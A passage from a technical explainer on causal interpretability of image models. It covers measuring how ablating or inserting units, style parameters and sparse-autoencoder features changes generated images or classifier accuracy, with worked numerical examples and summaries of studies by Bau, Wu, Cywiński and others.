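Bau and colleagues combine the two operations in one number, the average causal effect (ACE). Let $U$ be a set of units and $P$ the positions at which the researcher changes them. The generator's later layers $f$ turn the altered activations into two versions of the same image:

$$x_a = f(0,\ \text{all other activations}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\ \text{all other activations}).$$

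In $x_a$ the units in $U$ are off, and in $x_i$ they have the high value $k$. A segmentation network then marks where concept $c$ is present, written $s_c(x)$. The ACE is the difference between the two averages over random inputs $z$ and positions $P$:

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)].$$

A rare concept would have a small ACE even if the units controlled it completely, because it covers few pixels. To make concepts comparable, Bau and colleagues divide the ACE by the amount of the concept in unaltered images, $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]$.

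In an invented example, trees fill 10% of all pixels in a generator's images. With set A forced on, they fill 16%, and with set A forced off, 4%. The normalised effect is

$$\frac{16 - 4}{10} = 1.2.$$

With set B forced on, trees fill 10.3%, and with it forced off, 9.8%, so the normalised effect is 0.5/10 = 0.05. If the units in set B had a higher IoU with trees than those in set A, they would be the better tree "detectors", but they would still have almost no influence on the trees, which set A would control.

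Adding the effects of ablation and insertion together can hide important differences between sets of units. Suppose that trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, and that they cover 22% with a set C forced on and still 10% with it forced off. Set C has the same ACE as set A, 1.2, but switching it off has no effect on the trees. Insertion can also dominate the total. Ablation can contribute at most 1, when every tree disappears, while insertion could in principle contribute up to 9 by filling the image with trees. For a concept that normally covers 1% of the pixels, the limit for insertion is 99. Reporting the two effects separately is therefore safer. Bau and colleagues did this in their main experiments, giving the share of pixels removed for ablations and the new door pixels for insertions.

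The choice of positions also affects the result. Bau and colleagues changed the units over the whole image for ablations, and at one randomly chosen position at a time for insertions. When ablations are measured over the whole image, an object that only moves, like the StyleGAN blemish, doesn't count as removed.

### Searching for a set of units

Measuring the ACE of a given set is straightforward, but a layer with 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20, far too many to find the best one by testing them all. Bau and colleagues therefore give each unit a continuous weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 instead of either including or excluding it.

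The weight determines how strongly the program intervenes on a unit with activation $r_u$:

$$\text{off: } (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u, \qquad \text{on: } \alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u)\,r_u.$$

If a unit has an activation of 4 and a high value of 6, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 4 = 3 for the partial ablation and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5 for the partial insertion. A weight of 1 gives the full ablation (0) and the full insertion (6), and a weight of 0 leaves the activation at 4 in both cases.

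Because the weights can change gradually, the program can improve all of them together in small steps. It looks for the weights

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha\bigl(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\,\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\bigr).$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. After each step, the program moves any weight outside the range 0 to 1 back into it.

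Bau and colleagues added the penalty to get a minimal set of units, but it discourages large weights without favouring a short list. If two duplicate units have equal effects that add up, a weight of 1 on one of them has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on each. The penalty is 1 in the first case and $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$ in the second, so the search spreads the weight across both. This makes the set larger, but it also helps to find duplicates, which testing one unit at a time could miss.

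The search starts from the results of dissection. Each unit's first weight is its IoU with the concept divided by the highest IoU of any unit:

$$\alpha_u = \frac{\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}}{\max_v \mathrm{IoU}_{v,c}}.$$

Three units with IoUs of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03 would start with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The search can then raise the weight of a low-IoU unit if changing it affects the concept, or lower the weight of a high-IoU unit.

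At each step the program samples new random inputs and positions. Most positions would be uninformative for a rare concept such as doors, because no change to the units will make a door appear in places like the sky. The program therefore takes half of its positions from places where the concept is present and an ablation could remove it. It takes the other half from places where the concept is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer took its high value. Bau and colleagues evaluate the finished set of units with uniform sampling, because otherwise the measured effect would describe only the places where the intervention was most likely to work.

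In the last step, the program keeps the 20 largest weights and sets the rest to zero. The number 20 is a convention that allows different concepts and generators to be compared fairly.

### How well does matching predict control?

Bau and colleagues compared two rankings of tree units in the church generator, one from the search and one by IoU, by switching off successively larger sets of units from each. They report that switching off the units ranked by the search had a stronger effect on trees. This is expected because the search selects units for their combined effect, while IoU scores each unit separately and doesn't measure its effect.

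In their 2020 study, however, Bau and colleagues selected units by IoU alone, and ablating the top 20 still removed more than half of the tree pixels. For trees in this generator, a unit's IoU is therefore a useful guide to whether it controls the concept. Selecting by IoU also makes a later ablation an independent test, because IoU does not use the unit's effect on the image. When units are selected because they changed the trees, a large effect on the same images is partly a result of the selection.

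Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, provide numbers on how often the best-matching unit controls an attribute. They studied StyleGAN2, a portrait generator in which every unit has a style parameter that regulates how strongly its feature map varies. For each of 26 attributes, such as grey hair, they collected 1,000 portraits that clearly had the attribute. They expressed each style parameter as a deviation from its average over all portraits, in standard deviations, and ranked the parameters by

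$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u},$$

where $\mu_u$ is the mean deviation in the selected portraits and $\sigma_u$ is its spread. If grey-haired portraits deviate by 2 on average with a spread of 0.5, the parameter's score is 4. A high score means that the parameter has an unusual and consistent value in these portraits. It might get such a score because it controls wrinkles, which tend to accompany grey hair.

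For each attribute, Wu and colleagues changed each of the 30 highest-ranked parameters and judged the resulting portraits by eye. For 16 of the 26 attributes, at least one parameter controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those 16, the first-ranked one did. For the other ten, including high cheekbones and youth, they found no single parameter that changed the attribute cleanly, though they would have missed any ranked below 30th.

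Different ways of intervening can also identify different components as important. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, examined the 100 random numbers that a GAN turned into small grey pictures of clothes. They first changed each number separately and recorded how much a classifier's score for a garment changed. Then they optimised weights for all the numbers together, with the same kind of penalty as in the search for tree units. The two lists of important numbers overlapped by 75% on average, ranging from 40% for coats to 100% for sandals. The numbers are inputs to the generator, not hidden units, but the result illustrates why ranking components individually may not identify the best set.

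### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation and insertion test different claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Inserting 20 door units does not establish sufficiency by this definition, because the other 492 units in the layer are still active. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses weaker wording that fits the experiments better. It says that ablation suggests necessity on a certain distribution of inputs, and that steering suggests sufficiency in a context. For example, inserting door units can be enough to produce a door on a brick wall but not in the sky.

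In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two small circuits to explain why ablation and insertion can each miss units that the other finds. Their guide is about language models, but the reasoning also applies to image models. Suppose the later layers draw a door only where a door unit and a wall unit are both active. Switching off either unit removes the door, so ablation finds both. Where both are inactive, forcing one on does nothing, so insertion finds neither. Now suppose the later layers draw a door if either of two door units is active. Forcing on either unit produces a door, so insertion finds both. Switching off one leaves the door in place because the other is enough, so ablation finds neither.

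*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem of duplicates with an example from philosophy. Two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither was a cause, because the bottle still breaks each time.

A backup that activates only when the original fails is also hard to detect. In one language-model experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that had added 10 points to the right answer's score would lower that score by only 3 points.

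It is uncertain how often exact duplicates occur. Mueller points out that the contributions of several components often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. He also notes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown exact duplicates acting at the same time in a large language model. The tree experiment in the church generator is consistent with additive contributions, since the trees gradually disappeared as more units were ablated. If any one of those units had been enough to produce every tree, the trees would have stayed until the last unit was ablated.

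*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that without further assumptions, the result of copying a unit's activation from one image to another puts no limit on the result of switching the unit off, or vice versa. This may be because the two operations change the activation by different amounts. If a unit has an activation of 5 in an image with a door and 4 in an image without one, copying its activation from the first image to the second changes it by only 1, while switching it off changes it by 4 or 5. Copying tests the difference between the two images, while switching off tests everything the unit contributes, including what it does when there is no door.

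Mueller therefore recommends counting a component as a cause if switching it off weakens the behaviour or forcing it on produces it. He also recommends testing sets of components. Trying all sets is impossible, but a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the unit that increases the effect most, is a reasonable compromise. Choosing 20 units from 512 this way would take 512 + 511 + … + 493 = 10,050 tests.

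*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that inserting a feature by forcing it on may bypass the computation that would normally produce it. A set of units might produce doors when a researcher forces them on, even though the generator normally draws doors in another way. It therefore helps to check whether the units are active when the generator draws a door without intervention, and whether that door disappears when they are turned off. Dissection makes the first check, so a match between a unit and a concept still counts as evidence after an insertion has succeeded.

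Joshi and colleagues set a higher standard for necessity. They treat it as a claim that a particular output would have been different without these units, and argue that an average effect over many inputs cannot support that claim. A researcher would also have to specify what stays fixed. Mueller is more optimistic about testing such claims, because researchers have full control over a network's computation. For a GAN, he seems right about testing whether units were necessary for a particular image. The same random numbers always produce the same image if the generator adds no other noise, so a researcher can regenerate an image of a tree with 20 units turned off and see whether the tree is gone. But Joshi and colleagues are right that a positive result does not make those 20 units *the* mechanism for trees, since a different set might have the same effect.

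### What a sound comparison needs

The altered and unaltered images should come from the same random input. Generated images of churches differ greatly in how many trees they show, and this variation can hide the effect of a few units. Suppose tree cover has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across images, while the effect of an ablation has a standard deviation of 3. Comparing 100 altered images with 100 unrelated ones gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Comparing each of the 100 altered images with its own original reduces this to 0.3 points. In generators that add random noise in later layers, that noise must stay the same too.

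A second comparison is with the same number of random units, as in the artifact experiment of Bau and colleagues. This comparison is lenient, since many random units may be barely active where the trees are. A stricter one would use units that are just as active there but match another concept.

A test must also measure what happens to other concepts. Setting a whole layer to zero would remove every tree, but also the church. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an ablation as successful only if the model loses the targeted ability and its other behaviour stays the same. This is harder with larger sets of units. The FID rose steeply as Tousi and colleagues switched off more units.

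Wu and colleagues measure such side effects with a score called Attribute Dependency. They change a portrait until a classifier's score for the target attribute, such as lipstick, has moved by a fixed amount. They then use classifiers for other attributes to measure what else has changed, and divide each change by the standard deviation of that attribute's score. If three other attributes change by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, the mean dependency is 0.2 and the maximum is 0.3. Because the target changes by the same amount each time, a method can't score well just because its effect is weak. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing single style parameters had smaller side effects than two established methods that change many parameters together. The measure misses any side effect for which there is no classifier.

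Researchers should also measure the effect on images that they did not use to choose the units. Suppose that none of a layer's 512 units affects trees, but that random variation shifts each measured effect by about one percentage point. The largest of the 512 measurements will then be around three points, and the unit with that measurement will look like a tree unit. Its apparent effect will disappear on new images. In their classifier experiments, Bau and colleagues guarded against this by ranking units on the training photographs, then using held-out photographs to measure the effect of removing them. With a generator, researchers can easily make new images from new random numbers. Mueller also recommends testing on data that differ from the original set in a controlled way. For tree units, this could mean images of churches in winter or in cities.

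### When the measuring instrument is wrong

All of these measurements depend on the segmentation network, which finds materials more reliably than objects. Bau and colleagues report a mean IoU of 54.2% for materials, 28.8% for parts of objects and 23.4% for whole objects. Some of the network's errors cancel out in the normalised effect. If it finds only 80% of tree pixels in every condition, set A in the example above goes from 12.8% to 3.2% with a baseline of 8%, and its normalised effect is still 1.2. But if the network wrongly labels an extra 2% of every image as trees, the difference remains 12 points while the baseline rises to 12%, so the effect falls to 1.0.

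Errors that depend on the intervention are more serious. For example, trees that survive an ablation may be small and misshapen, and the network may find only 40% of them but 80% of normal trees. Set A would then go from 12.8% to 1.6%, and its measured effect would be 11.2/8 = 1.4, which is more than the true value.

A program that checks only whether each image contains a concept can also miss an effect. If an ablation halves the area of every tree, the share of tree pixels falls by half, but the number of images that contain a tree stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against yes-or-no measures when looking for relevant components, because several components may each contribute too little to change the answer.

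Dissection's labels can also be wrong, although raters accepted 149 of the 154 they checked in the living-room generator. Bau and colleagues collected 3,728 descriptions for this check, from five to nine people per unit, and counted a unit as consistently described if at least half of those people used the same word. Dissection's label matched the human word exactly for 104 of the 154 units, and most of the other labels differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa".

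Raters rejected the five labels because they saw only the 20 images in which each unit was most active, while dissection used 1,000. One unit was mostly active on sofas in its top images but mostly on ceilings in the larger sample, so dissection's label, "ceiling", may be the better description. A researcher who took the unit for a sofa unit could mistake a change in the ceiling for a side effect. The check also leaves out the 311 units that people did not describe consistently. It tests only what the units match, not what they control.

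Distorted images are known to cause false labels. The segmentation network had found "sky" and "ground" in the older bedroom GAN. Bau and colleagues scored each of that GAN's units by FID, as in their automatic search for artifact units. When they ignored units with an FID of 55 or more, the labels "sky", "ground" and "building" disappeared. They add that the right cut-off depends on the kind of images.

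This filter removes units whose most active images are unrealistic without any intervention, but an intervention can also create distorted images. If forced units produce a green smear that the segmentation network labels as a tree, the ACE rises even though no tree has appeared. The search for a causal set is especially prone to this error because it selects whatever weights raise the network's tree count. Human judges, or a second segmentation network not used in the search, could check whether the new pixels look like trees.

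## Which value should a unit be set to: zero, a negative number or a large positive one?

In the GAN experiments described so far, switching a unit off meant setting it to zero. Whether zero amounts to "off" depends on the values the unit takes without intervention, which depend on the network's activation function.

### When zero is not "off"

A filter in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $a$, and an activation function turns this sum into the unit's activation. The VGG-16 classifier uses a rectifier, $\max(0, a)$, which replaces every negative sum with zero, so zero is the lowest value a unit in VGG-16 can have. Its later layers received zeros as input very often during training.

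The generators behave differently. Karras and colleagues, who designed the Progressive GAN and its successors StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, used a leaky rectifier:

$$\mathrm{LReLU}(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \ge 0,\\ 0.2\,a & \text{if } a < 0.\end{cases}$$

Some image generators shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero, so a sum of 3 gives an activation of 3 and a sum of −3 gives −0.6. A tree unit in such a generator can be negative where there is no tree, and setting it to zero there raises its activation.

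Suppose that a unit has the value 3 at the four tree positions of an 8 × 8 map and −0.5 at the other 60. Zeroing the whole map lowers four activations by 3 and raises sixty by 0.5, so the sum over the map rises from −18 to 0. Even at the tree positions, zero is higher than the unit's usual value over grass or sky. To recreate the state "no tree here", a researcher would have to use −0.5. Bau and colleagues still removed more than half of the tree pixels by using zero in their Progressive GANs, though a lower value might have removed more.

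In diffusion models, the meaning of zero depends on the type of unit. The convolutional blocks of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, apply a smooth function whose lowest value is about −0.28. The values $V$ in cross-attention come from a plain matrix multiplication and can have either sign, so zero lies somewhere in the middle of their range. For a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), zero means "absent", because the encoder keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The SAE's decoder therefore practically never received negative activations in training.

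### Two units that support the same tree

An invented example shows how much the choice of value can matter. Suppose that a later layer computes the evidence for a tree from two units, A and B:

$$\text{tree evidence} = 1.5A + 0.8B - 2,$$

and that a tree appears when the result is above zero. In one image A is 3 and B is 4. Unit A never exceeds 4 in ordinary images, and its average over all images is 0.4. B stays at 4 while a researcher changes A:

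| Value of A | Where the value comes from | Tree evidence | Tree? |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 3 | Unchanged | 5.7 | Yes |
| 0.4 | A's mean over all images | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0 | Zero | 1.2 | Yes |
| −0.2 | Copied from an image without a tree | 0.9 | Yes |
| −1 | Negative constant | −0.3 | No |
| 8 | Twice the usual maximum | 13.2 | Yes |
| 20 | Five times the usual maximum | 31.2 | Yes |

If only A is changed, the tree disappears only when A is set to the negative constant. A does not carry the tree alone, because B contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2 without A. Setting A to −1 removes its contribution of 4.5 and subtracts another 1.5 from B's, leaving 1.7, which is below the threshold. Zeroing B alone leaves the tree in place, because A's contribution is still 2.5 above the threshold. The tree also disappears when the researcher zeroes both units, which shows how the concept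 is divided between them.

A unit that has almost nothing to do with trees can remove a tree from an image if its value is negative enough. Suppose a third unit, C, is normally zero and has a weight of only 0.1 in the sum. Setting C to −60 lowers the evidence from 5.7 to −0.3. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants the tree gone, but someone who wants to know what A does should compare its effect with that of other units pushed equally far below their usual values.

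Large positive values can remove other objects from the image, because other parts of the network also use A. For example, if the evidence for a building is $4 - 0.3A$, it falls from 3.1 when A is 3 to −2 when A is 20, so the tree remains but the church behind it disappears.

### Means and copied values

Setting a unit to its mean instead of zero preserves the average value to which the later layers' weights and offsets were fitted during training. But the mean can be a value that hardly ever occurs. A door unit that is at 6 in 5% of positions and at 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.3, which corresponds to neither the presence nor the absence of a door. The mean over all images also includes those with the concept, so using it leaves a little of the concept everywhere. For removal, the mean over places without the concept is better.

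A value copied from another image is at least one that the network has produced. In *Counterfactuals Uncover the Modular Structure of Deep Generative Models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) generated two images, replaced the values of a group of channels in the first with those of the same channels in the second, and looked at which part of the first image changed. They then grouped channels that affected the same part.

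Copying several units at once from a donor image also keeps their values consistent with each other, whereas setting each unit to a separate constant may produce a combination that no image contains. However, the result depends on the donor. If the donor has a tree on the left and the original has one on the right, copying the whole feature map may move the tree instead of removing it. Researchers can reduce this dependence by averaging the effect over many donors. Copying also tests only the difference between the two images.

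### StyleSpace: one parameter, two directions

In the StyleGAN2 generators that Wu and colleagues studied, a learned linear step computes each unit's style parameter, so the parameter can lie above or below its average. They edit an image by raising or lowering a single parameter and show both results side by side. In portraits, four parameters separately control features of the ears, such as their visibility, their shape and the presence of an earring.

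Their list of controlling parameters suggests that opposite attributes can share a parameter. The same parameter ranks highest for both black hair and blond hair, presumably in opposite directions. Three of the four parameters for a receding hairline are also among the eight that control bangs. Testing such a parameter in only one direction, or only at zero, would miss one of its two effects.

Wu and colleagues find these parameters in two ways. One is to rank them by $\theta_u$, as described in the previous section. That ranking used 1,000 examples per attribute, but for sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 20 examples put a correct parameter among the top five more than 92% of the time, as long as the search was limited to parameters acting on the relevant part of the face.

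The other method does not need examples of an attribute. For each generated image, a program computes how strongly every part of the picture would respond to a tiny change in a parameter. This gives a gradient map $G_u$, which the program compares with the segmented regions of the image, such as hair or mouth. If $M_c$ is the region of category $c$, the overlap score is

$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^{2}},$$

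where the threshold $t$ makes the responding area exactly as large as the region. The square in the denominator favours small regions. If the responding area covers 80 of the 100 cells in a hair region, the score is 80/10,000 = 0.008. If it covers 16 of the 20 cells in a mouth region, also 80%, the score is 16/400 = 0.04.

The program repeats this for 1,000 images. It keeps a parameter if the same category has the highest score in most of them, and at least twice as often as the next most frequent category. In the portrait generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 parameters that act on feature maps passed this test, compared with 421 of 5,376 in a bedroom generator and 913 of 5,952 in a car generator. Unlike the IoU of network dissection, this score measures an effect on the image, but only the effect of an extremely small change. A large change can have a different effect.

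Neither method finds everything. The gradient method found one parameter for arched eyebrows and another for bushy eyebrows, both of which the ranking by examples had missed.

### How to hold the strength constant

Attribute Dependency, Wu and colleagues' measure of side effects from the previous section, requires every edit to change a classifier's score for the target attribute by the same amount. They used amounts between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation. Their program finds the step size for each image by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains it.

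Wu and colleagues use the classifier's raw output as the score, before it is converted to a probability. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so light and strong lipstick can both get a probability of nearly 100% even though their raw scores differ. The raw score is still biased. The lipstick classifier may give a negative score, meaning no lipstick, to a man who is clearly wearing it, because lipstick and gender were correlated in its training photographs. They therefore rely on how the score changes and ignore whether the score itself is positive or negative.

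They also measure how much the classifiers' scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. In a control group, they keep all style parameters the same and change only the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds, which slightly alters the texture of hair, skin and background. The scores still shift a little, so a change counts as a side effect only if it is larger than this shift.

Wu and colleagues warn that too much strength makes the images unrealistic and leads the classifiers to give unexpected results. They set an upper limit by hand, at a level where almost all portraits showed the attribute strongly and still looked real. They also left out the quarter of portraits that were furthest from having the attribute, because edits strong enough to add it were less likely to look realistic. Their scores therefore come from a range of edits chosen to look realistic, and are little guide to edits outside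 it.

### SAeUron: scaling sparse features below zero

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used negative values to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion. They tested their method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on the output of a different cross-attention block. They chose the blocks by bypassing each one in turn and finding which bypass most damaged the style or the object. Each SAE takes vectors of 1,280 numbers as input and has 20,480 features.

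The features to change are those that are active mainly when the concept is present. Let $\mu_i(D_c)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ in images with concept $c$, and $\mu_i(D_{\neg c})$ its average in images without it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the feature's score is

$$\mathrm{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}.$$

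Suppose the averages of all features add up to 30 in both sets. A feature that averages 0.6 for bears and 0.03 otherwise scores 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. A feature for fur that averages 0.6 for bears and 0.48 otherwise scores only 0.004. Cywiński and Deja compute scores separately for every denoising step and keep the features above a very high threshold. This leaves one feature per step for each style and an average of 1.9 for each object. Like the IoU, this score does not use the feature's effect on the image, so the intervention that follows is an independent test.

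At each position, the program changes the activation $f_i$ of a selected feature if it is above the feature's average over the whole validation set:

$$f_i \leftarrow \gamma_c\,\mu_i(D_c)\,f_i, \qquad \gamma_c < 0.$$

If a feature averages 0.5 in images of the concept and has an activation of 0.8 at some position, $\gamma_c = -1$ turns it into −0.4 and $\gamma_c = -30$ turns it into −12. Both values reverse the feature's contribution instead of just removing it, though Cywiński and Deja call this ablation. RecSAEI, described in a later section, also scales features below zero.

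For every style, $\gamma_c = -1$ gave satisfactory results. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned the multiplier separately on validation images and ended up with very different values:

| Multiplier $\gamma_c$ | Objects |
|---:|---|
| −1 | Flames, jellyfish, towers, waterfalls |
| −5 | Bears, birds, butterflies, humans, sea, statues |
| −10 | Rabbits, sandwiches |
| −15 | Dogs |
| −20 | Flowers, horses, trees |
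| −30 | Architecture, cats, fish, frogs |

These multipliers can't be used to rank how firmly each object is anchored in the model, because the effective factor is $\gamma_c$ times the feature's average activation. A multiplier of −30 with an average of 0.1 gives a factor of −3, the same as a multiplier of −1 with an average of 3.

The large multipliers may partly make up for features that the selection left out. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains its SAE with labelled concepts, criticises SAeUron because an SAE trained without labels may spread one concept over several features. If the program changes only two of the features for "cat", a strongly negative value can cancel what the others contribute, just as A = −1 cancelled part of B. Removing the cat then doesn't prove that the model stored "cat" in those two features.

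Cywiński and Deja also tested the selected features in the opposite direction, giving the model an empty prompt and adding the decoder directions of a style's features with a positive multiplier. The images took on the style, so the features can produce it in this setting, which removal alone could not show.

### What SAeUron's results say about image quality

After a style was removed, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of the images whose prompts asked for it, but still recognised 98.7% of the other styles and 98.1% of the objects. Removing an object succeeded in only 84.2% of images, and the classifier then recognised 90.1% of the other objects but only 76.8% of the styles. The FID was 61.4, fourth best among ten methods whose scores ranged from 54.2 to 182.0.

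Damage from the stronger multipliers may explain part of the difference between styles and objects, but the object experiments also used a different block, a different SAE and more features per concept, which could also contribute. Cywiński and Deja report the multipliers they chose and a single FID for the method, so their results don't show how quality changes as the multiplier gets stronger. Testing this would require varying the multiplier from 0 to −30 for a single object, such as cats, with everything else unchanged.

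At high strength, the success rate can also mislead because it counts every image in which the classifier does not recognise the concept, including images the intervention has ruined. It can also count successful removals as failures. When Cywiński and Deja attacked their own method with prompts designed to bring removed objects back, the success rate fell sharply, although the objects remained absent from the images. Nothing had replaced the objects, so the classifier guessed largely at random and sometimes picked the removed one. A separate measure of how well the image matches the object's name rose only from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after it.

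In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE to the text encoder, before the prompt reaches the image network. They multiplied the selected features by factors between −8 and 0 and inspected the resulting images. A factor of −2 was enough to remove celebrities and artists' styles, while removing nudity took −4. These thresholds are based on example images rather than a count, but they show that no single negative factor suits every concept.

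Tian and colleagues avoid much of the damage to other images by leaving most prompts unchanged. Their program changes the text representation only if the SAE's reconstruction error indicates that the prompt contains a target concept. At factors below −2, it correctly left unchanged more than 95% of a sample of 10,000 prompts from real users. This filter limits how many images can be damaged, but it does not reduce the damage to images the program does change.

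### Response, saturation and damage

A dose-response curve for a concept unit plots the amount of the concept in the image against the value given to the unit. As the value rises, the amount of the concept often increases at first and then levels off. At still higher values, the rest of the image deteriorates.

The example with A and B can produce all three if the layer draws trees gradually instead of all at once. Suppose that evidence $e$ produces a share $1/(1+e^{-x})$ of a full tree, with $x$ standing for the tree evidence, and that the same formula applies to the building, whose evidence is $4 - 0.3A$. With B still at 4, the results are:

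| Value of A | Tree evidence | Share of tree drawn | Building evidence | Share of building drawn |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −4 | −4.8 | 1% | 5.2 | 99% |
| −1 | −0.3 | 43% | 4.3 | 99% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 77% | 4.0 | 98% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 99.7% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 8 | 13.2 | 100% | 1.6 | 83% |
| 20 | 31.2 | 100% | −2.0 | 12% |

Between −4 and 3, the tree changes and the building barely does. Above 3, almost no more tree can be added, but A continues to reduce the evidence for the building. Side effects can therefore keep growing after the intended effect has stopped growing. In a real case from D-Scope, a method covered in a later section, doubling the strength added side effects without any gain.

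Damage also occurs because the later layers never received such values during training. Their weights were adjusted only for the activations that occurred then, so nothing ensures a sensible result outside that range. Even the insertion values of Bau and colleagues, which are individually ordinary, can form a combination that never occurred in training. For example, twenty door units might often have their usual door values together on a wall, but never in the middle of the sky.

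Normalisation can spread the effect of one extreme value to every other unit. The Progressive GAN divides the activations at each position by their root mean square, the square root of the average of their squares. Suppose that all 512 units at a position have a magnitude of 1, so the root mean square is also 1. If a researcher sets 20 of them to 20 before this step, it becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{492 \times 1^2 + 20 \times 20^2}{512}} \approx 4.1.$$

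The other 492 units shrink to about a quarter of their previous values, even though the researcher did not set them. This alone may cause a wall or window that depends on them to fade.

The largest usable change also depends on where in the network it is made. StyleGAN2 has 3,040 style parameters that affect only how feature maps are converted into colours. When Wu and colleagues added random changes to these parameters, with a spread of 15 times their normal standard deviation, the colours changed but faces and cars kept their shapes. No later filter processes these values, so even extreme ones can't disrupt the rest of the image generation.

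The strength of a correction also depends on how many units and layers it changes. Tousi and colleagues varied both when correcting defective portraits. Reducing 20% of the units in each layer gave the best FID. Extending the correction as far as layer 9 or 12 made the FID much worse, but which earlier layer they stopped at made little difference. They also tried varying the correction across the image, reducing units most at positions that looked defective and leaving unmarked areas largely unchanged.

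### What a strength sweep should report

A strength sweep repeats the same intervention at many values. It should include the unchanged activation, zero, and values on both sides of the unit's usual range. The report should also state how the unit's activations are distributed in ordinary images, because a raw number such as 20 is hard to interpret without that context. For unit A, 20 is five times the usual maximum, but it would be normal for a unit that often reaches 30. When the value is a multiplier, readers also need to know the activation it multiplies, as the SAeUron example shows.

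The sweep should measure the amount of the target concept, changes in other concepts and image quality at every value. Averages can hide differences between images. If a value removes the tree completely from half of the images and has no effect on the others, the average reduction is 50%, the same as if every tree had lost half its area. Reporting the share of images with a clear effect and the share with visible damage would distinguish these cases.

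The comparison units or directions should be changed in the same way and by the same amount relative to their usual variation. If pushing a random unit ten standard deviations below its average also removes trees, the effect is probably due more to the strength of the change than to the tree unit. A condition with no intended change, like the one Wu and colleagues used, shows how much of the measured effect is noise in the classifiers.

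A researcher who picks the best strength after seeing the results needs to test it on new images, as with the choice of units. Cywiński and Deja chose their multipliers on validation prompts and evaluated them on separate benchmark prompts. The results for every strength tested are still worth publishing alongside the chosen value, because they show whether the method works over a broad range or only at one carefully tuned strength.

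## What does changing a unit do to an image classifier?

A classifier outputs a label, so switching off its snow units can change only the label a photograph gets, not the snow in it. Researchers therefore measure how a unit affects classification accuracy, and the effect depends on whether they look at one label or all labels together.

### Recognising ski resorts with a few units

In 2020, Bau and colleagues switched off units in the 512-unit last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 scene classifier by setting them to zero, without retraining the network. For each of the 365 scenes, they ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when each was off.

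Accuracy for a single scene was measured on a balanced two-way test, such as telling ski resorts from all other scenes. Ski resorts count for half of the score and all other scenes for the rest. A network that never used the label "ski resort" would get every ski resort wrong and everything else right, so it would score 50%.

| Units switched off | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
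|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognises about 63% of ski resort scenes at a score of 81.4%, and only about 7% at a score of 53.5%.

Turning off the top 20 units for ski resorts lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes by only 0.7 percentage points. A single scene can account for at most 0.27 points of that drop, so the units must also have helped the classifier recognize other scenes.

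The last row of the table comes close to testing whether a small set of units is sufficient to recognize a scene. Unlike in the door insertions, 492 of the layer's 512 units were turned off. The remaining 20 still separated ski resorts from other scenes almost as well as the full layer did, but accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%, so they were of little use for anything else.

Ski resorts are typical in this respect. On average over the 365 scenes, switching off a scene's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. For some scenes, accuracy improved when the least important units were off.

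The lists for different scenes overlap a lot. Each of the 365 lists has 20 of the 512 units, so the average unit is on about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues found that units ranking among the top four for many scenes also tend to have a higher IoU with a concept. A plausible reason is that things like snow or beds occur in many scenes, while a unit that helps with just one scene can match a mixture of patterns that has no everyday name.

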